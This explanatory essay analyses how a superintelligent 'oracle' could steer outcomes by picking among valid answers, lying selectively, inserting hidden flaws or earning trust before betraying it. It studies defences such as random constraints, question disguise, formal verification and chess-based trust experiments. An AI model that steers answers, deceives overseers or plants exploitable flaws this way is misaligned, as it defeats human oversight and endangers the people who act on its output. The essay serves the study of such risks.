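A steering oracle can concentrate its false answers where they affect the result. It can answer truthfully about sets that no solution passes, and about sets that several solutions pass if w* isn't among them, because the verifier discards both. If exactly one solution passes and it isn't w*, the oracle answers that none does. If w* passes along with others, the oracle answers as if only w* passed. In either case, at most about half of its answers about that set need to be false. These two cases make up a share of order 1/n of all sets, so with 300 variables the oracle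 can choose the solution by answering fewer than 1% of the questions falsely. With a suitable code, random errors at the same rate would almost never change the result.

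## How much harm the choice among valid solutions can do

The defences in the earlier sections limit which valid solution the reduction outputs, but they don't improve the valid solutions. How much the defences help therefore depends on which solutions the verifier's final check accepts.

When the problem is factoring, the oracle has no choice among valid solutions if the verifier requires the prime factors in increasing order. Each number has only one such list, so the oracle can only give the right answer or fail.

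A theorem can have many valid formal proofs, but the choice among them is harmless if only a checking program reads the proof, as in Christiano's slow scheme. The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes close to this case. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a printout would be far too long for any human to check, so mathematicians rely on Lean to check it. The choice among valid proofs could affect them only if the checker had a bug or they later searched the proof for ideas.

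Programs and plans are more dangerous because people execute them, including the parts that the check doesn't cover. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, a post on AI safety, gives an example in which someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list and a proof that it sorts correctly. The AI supplies both, but the program also starts a nuclear war. The proof is still valid because it covers only the sorting.

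### Are harmful solutions rare?

Fischer's hashing method assumes that harmful solutions are rare. He argued in *How to safely use an optimizer* that this is because an answer is dangerous only if something chose it to serve a different goal. A plan to take over the world is extremely hard to devise, so very few answers to an ordinary request should contain one.

This argument has a gap, because takeover plans may be very rare among all possible texts and still be common among those that meet a particular request. Fischer accepted that this happens when the request is too ambitious, such as an order for 10^30 paperclips sent to an AI that runs a paperclip factory. One commenter thought the assumption would also fail for almost any task big enough to change the world's prospects with AI, since such tasks tend to involve technology that could easily take over the world. The commenter found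 the method very useful for anything less ambitious.

Another commenter, Gwern, argued that harmful answers are common even for ordinary requests. A single omission can make a plan insecure, so there are far more insecure plans than secure ones. Gwern imagined an operator who asks an oracle dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer, studies every version and finds nothing suspicious. The plan stores its results in MongoDB, a widely used database, and nobody changes the default password. Within hours strangers have copied the backups, and the next day thousands of people are downloading the oracle. Comparing the plans could not have revealed the problem, because all of them left out the step of changing the password.

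Fischer replied that the operator could prevent this by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and running the plan on another machine. He thought ruling out deliberate sabotage was still extremely useful, because ordinary accidents and human hackers are much easier to defend against than a superintelligent adversary. Gwern answered that people had already connected AI models to the internet, which would once have seemed unlikely. Fischer agreed that his method doesn't solve that problem.

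Good evidence suggests that omissions of this kind are common. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes Anthropic's analysis of 25 major software projects. All 11 that were designed for logged-in users had code that outsiders could reach without logging in, when they should have been blocked. In one project, a setting meant to delay an identity check instead switched it off, and nobody noticed for 21 years. Many of these issues are needless exposures rather than proven ways to break in, but they arose without any hostile oracle.

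### One chosen bit and two random survivors

Gwern also argued that where harm is common, even one binary choice can be decisive. Suppose the oracle can choose between two respectable databases, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. In Gwern's account, PostgreSQL's developers fixed the default-password problem in the 1990s, so a plan that used PostgreSQL would have no chance of releasing the oracle. The oracle would therefore pick MongoDB every time and truthfully praise its flexibility.

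A commenter objected that this gives the oracle more power than Fischer's method does. If two random solutions survive the hash, the oracle can choose one of them or stay silent, but it can't set whichever bit it likes, because both survivors may, for example, use PostgreSQL. Fischer agreed, and said that measuring optimisation in bits is subtler than it looks.

A small calculation shows when the difference matters. Let q be the share of valid solutions that are harmful, and suppose the oracle wants one of those. If it chooses between two random survivors, it fails only when both are harmless, so it succeeds with probability

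1 − (1 − q)².

Suppose instead that the oracle can set one bit, that the valid solutions are evenly split on that bit, and that the rest of the choice is random. Setting the bit rules out half of the valid solutions. At worst, all the harmful ones remain, which doubles their share to 2q. The table treats the remaining solutions as independent random draws.

| How the solution is chosen | Risk if one in a million is harmful | Risk if one in two is harmful |
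|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 in a million | 50% |
| By the oracle, from two random survivors | about 2 in a million | 75% |
| At random, after the oracle sets one evenly split bit | at most 2 in a million | up to 100% |
| By the oracle, from a million random survivors | 63% | almost 100% |
| By the oracle, from all valid solutions | 100% | 100% |

When harmful solutions are rare, setting one bit and choosing between two random survivors give the oracle about equally little power to cause harm. When half the solutions are harmful, setting the right bit can make harm certain, while choosing between two random survivors leaves a 25% chance of avoiding it. The objection to Gwern's example is therefore correct, but the risk from random survivors can still be high. With seven survivors it would exceed 99%, and an oracle that may refuse once and get a fresh pair can raise the two-survivor risk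 from 75% to about 94%.

Setting an unevenly split bit can give an oracle much more power than setting an evenly split one. If only one valid plan in a million uses some obscure component, and only that component makes a plan harmful, then an oracle that can set the bit for it has as much power as one that can choose from all the solutions. The prefix-query algorithm gives a steering oracle this power.

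Random constraints cut the risk from certainty to about one in a million when harmful solutions are rare, but only to one in two when half the valid solutions are harmful. In the second case, the verifier needs a stricter check, such as a rule against default passwords, which would exclude Gwern's plan whichever database it used. Somebody has to think of that rule, though, while random constraints can be used without knowing what the harm would look like.

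### Asking only questions with checkable answers

*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* proposes avoiding the problem by restricting what people ask. In the post's view, an AI can do harm by breaking out of its computer or by choosing among its permitted answers. Preventing a breakout is an extremely hard but familiar engineering problem. To remove the choice of answers, people would ask only questions that have one right answer and for which they can detect a lie.

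The post's simplest design is a theorem prover that must prove a statement, disprove it or give up. As in Christiano's slow scheme, a checker reports only the outcome. If the AI gives up on more than 1% of questions, the operators shut it down. An AI that could answer all of 1,000 questions could still give up on ten, and its choice of which ten can carry about 78 bits. The post describes the design as safe enough but far too inefficient, because each run of a superhuman AI yields at most one bit.

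A more useful design would return whole solutions to NP search problems. Ideally, all of these problems could be translated into one problem that always has a single solution, but the post's author knew of no such problem. Valiant and Vazirani's random constraints come close for satisfiability, but they work only some of the time.

The post relies on disguise instead. It translates each question into the task of matching up two graphs, shuffles the vertices at random and undoes the shuffle after the AI has answered. An AI that doesn't know what the graphs represent can't tell which answer would start a war. (The post calls this task as hard as any in NP, but the version it defines is graph isomorphism, which is probably easier. Finding a copy of one graph inside another would serve the purpose.)

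The post also describes how the disguise could fail. Suppose many of the graphs encode all of Wikipedia. The AI might notice the repeated part, decode it and find an article about itself that mentions a common test problem. It could then wait for that problem, work out the shuffle and choose an answer that does harm once the operators unshuffle it.

One commenter thought this was the main weakness, since an AI that knows enough about the world can predict the original question. Like Christiano, the commenter suggested an AI with a narrow short-term goal, in this case finding the simplest proof. But the commenter thought such an AI would be hard to make, because training an AI on short-term tasks doesn't guarantee that it will have only short-term goals.

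A second commenter objected that the AI's hardware is part of the world its answers can affect, so the security problem is not separate from the problem of its goals. An advanced AI might also find a way to fool the proof checker. This commenter thought people would have to solve alignment before they could have a safe superintelligent solver, and asked why the AI should be looking for ways to harm them at all.

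Even a perfect solver would need exact questions. According to the post, it isn't clear how to turn an English description into a formal specification, but the solver might help by searching for one that is close enough to the English text. That would require a measure of closeness, and the oracle could exploit anything the measure didn't capture.

### What a proof about software leaves open

AI systems can now supply the kind of program proof the post refers to. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude derived mathematical specifications from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many different inputs to see whether it fails. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs.

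*Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language article on the project from РБК-Украина, lists the limits Anthropic gave. Each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The programs had to be single-threaded (doing one thing at a time), and they ran on a particular kind of processor in a mathematical model of Linux.

A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its output is correct. A sorting program could have such a proof and still leave the list unsorted. The proof also doesn't cover how people will set the program up. Every component in Gwern's cancer plan could be proven free of crashes, and the database could still be running with its default password.

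Unwritten rules are a large part of the difficulty. In a test described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 source code containing 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of rules that a program should follow but that its programmers often never wrote down. When the model reasoned informally about whether the code was correct, it found 8 bugs if it had to infer the rules and all 21 if the researchers supplied them. With ordinary code review, it found 11 and 20. An AI can therefore recover some missing requirements, but an operator who suspects the AI of steering can't rely on it to list them all.

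The program people run may also not match the proof. Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular AI model produced a particular reply. It exists as a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and working code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team won't promise that all three match, so somebody has to compare the Lean statements by hand.

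A specification can rule out some side effects. If it requires that a sorting program only read its input and write the sorted list, a program that also launches missiles does not meet the specification. Such a rule is much harder to write for a cancer plan, which has to affect the world in many ways to be useful. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that even verified applications may behave unexpectedly once people use them, because designers can't anticipate everything.

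### Testing human judgement with chess

When the specification doesn't settle which valid solution is better, people have to judge the oracle's suggestions themselves. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to study how well people could do this. A chess player receives advice from an AI that is far better at chess. The advice is meant either to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player knows only the probability of each. The player chooses a move before hearing the advice and may then keep it or switch to a suggested one. Comparing the two choices shows whether the advice had any effect.

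The researchers would vary the skill gap, the length of the messages and the player's freedom to ask questions. They would also look for the probability of a friendly oracle below which the player does best to ignore its advice. A threshold of 40%, for instance, would be worse news than one of 20%.

Miller and colleagues used a game with doors to show why good advice doesn't always prove that an oracle is trustworthy. The player opens two doors in turn, and the oracle suggests each. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small one, and the rest hide nothing. A hostile oracle would never reveal the great prize, because it couldn't do enough harm afterwards to make up for it. A player who finds the prize can therefore trust the next suggestion. But suppose one door hides a trap that works only when opened second and does far more harm than the prize does good. A hostile oracle would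 then reveal the prize to earn the player's trust.

They also suggested a task closer to steering, in which the player designs the cheapest bridge that survives certain stresses in a simulation. A hostile oracle would recommend changes that look like improvements but introduce a hidden flaw. Miller and colleagues warned that success in such games might make developers overconfident, and that the games would not prepare anyone for an oracle that can manipulate people into acting against their own interests.

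A small human trial followed in 2023. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player with one honest and two deceptive advisers beat a chess program but thought it 70% likely that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. That deceiver had planned to build trust and betray the player later, but the program's play collapsed before he could. He had also made up a warning that the player's queen might get trapped, which turned out to be accurate and saved the player from a serious mistake. In a second game, a beginner with much stronger advisers lost after following deceptive advice that the honest adviser had called a blunder. The organiser never ran a third game, so the trial is weak evidence of how often deception works.

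There is far more data on the value of a single well-placed move. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had two equally weak chess programs play each other while a much stronger one helped White. White averaged 0.515 points per game without help and essentially the same, 0.512, with one expert move at a random time. When the helper chose the moment well, one move raised the average to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. The helper was friendly, so the experiment doesn't measure deception, but it supports Gwern's point that the value of a choice depends heavily on where it is made.

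Experiments suggest that both AI and human judges are vulnerable when their only adviser argues for a wrong answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that weak AI judges did much worse in this situation than when two AIs debated. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which reviews this research, attributes many of the human judges' errors to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

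The skill gap between the overseer and the system also matters. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites experiments in which oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time against systems 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer, though results varied between tasks. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent would expect to score about 91%.

People can learn to discount bad advice if they find out the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants adjusted their reliance on an AI to its actual reliability when they received such feedback, and showed no significant adjustment without it. The verifier's final check shows whether a solution is valid, but people may learn about harms it doesn't cover only after they have carried out the plan.
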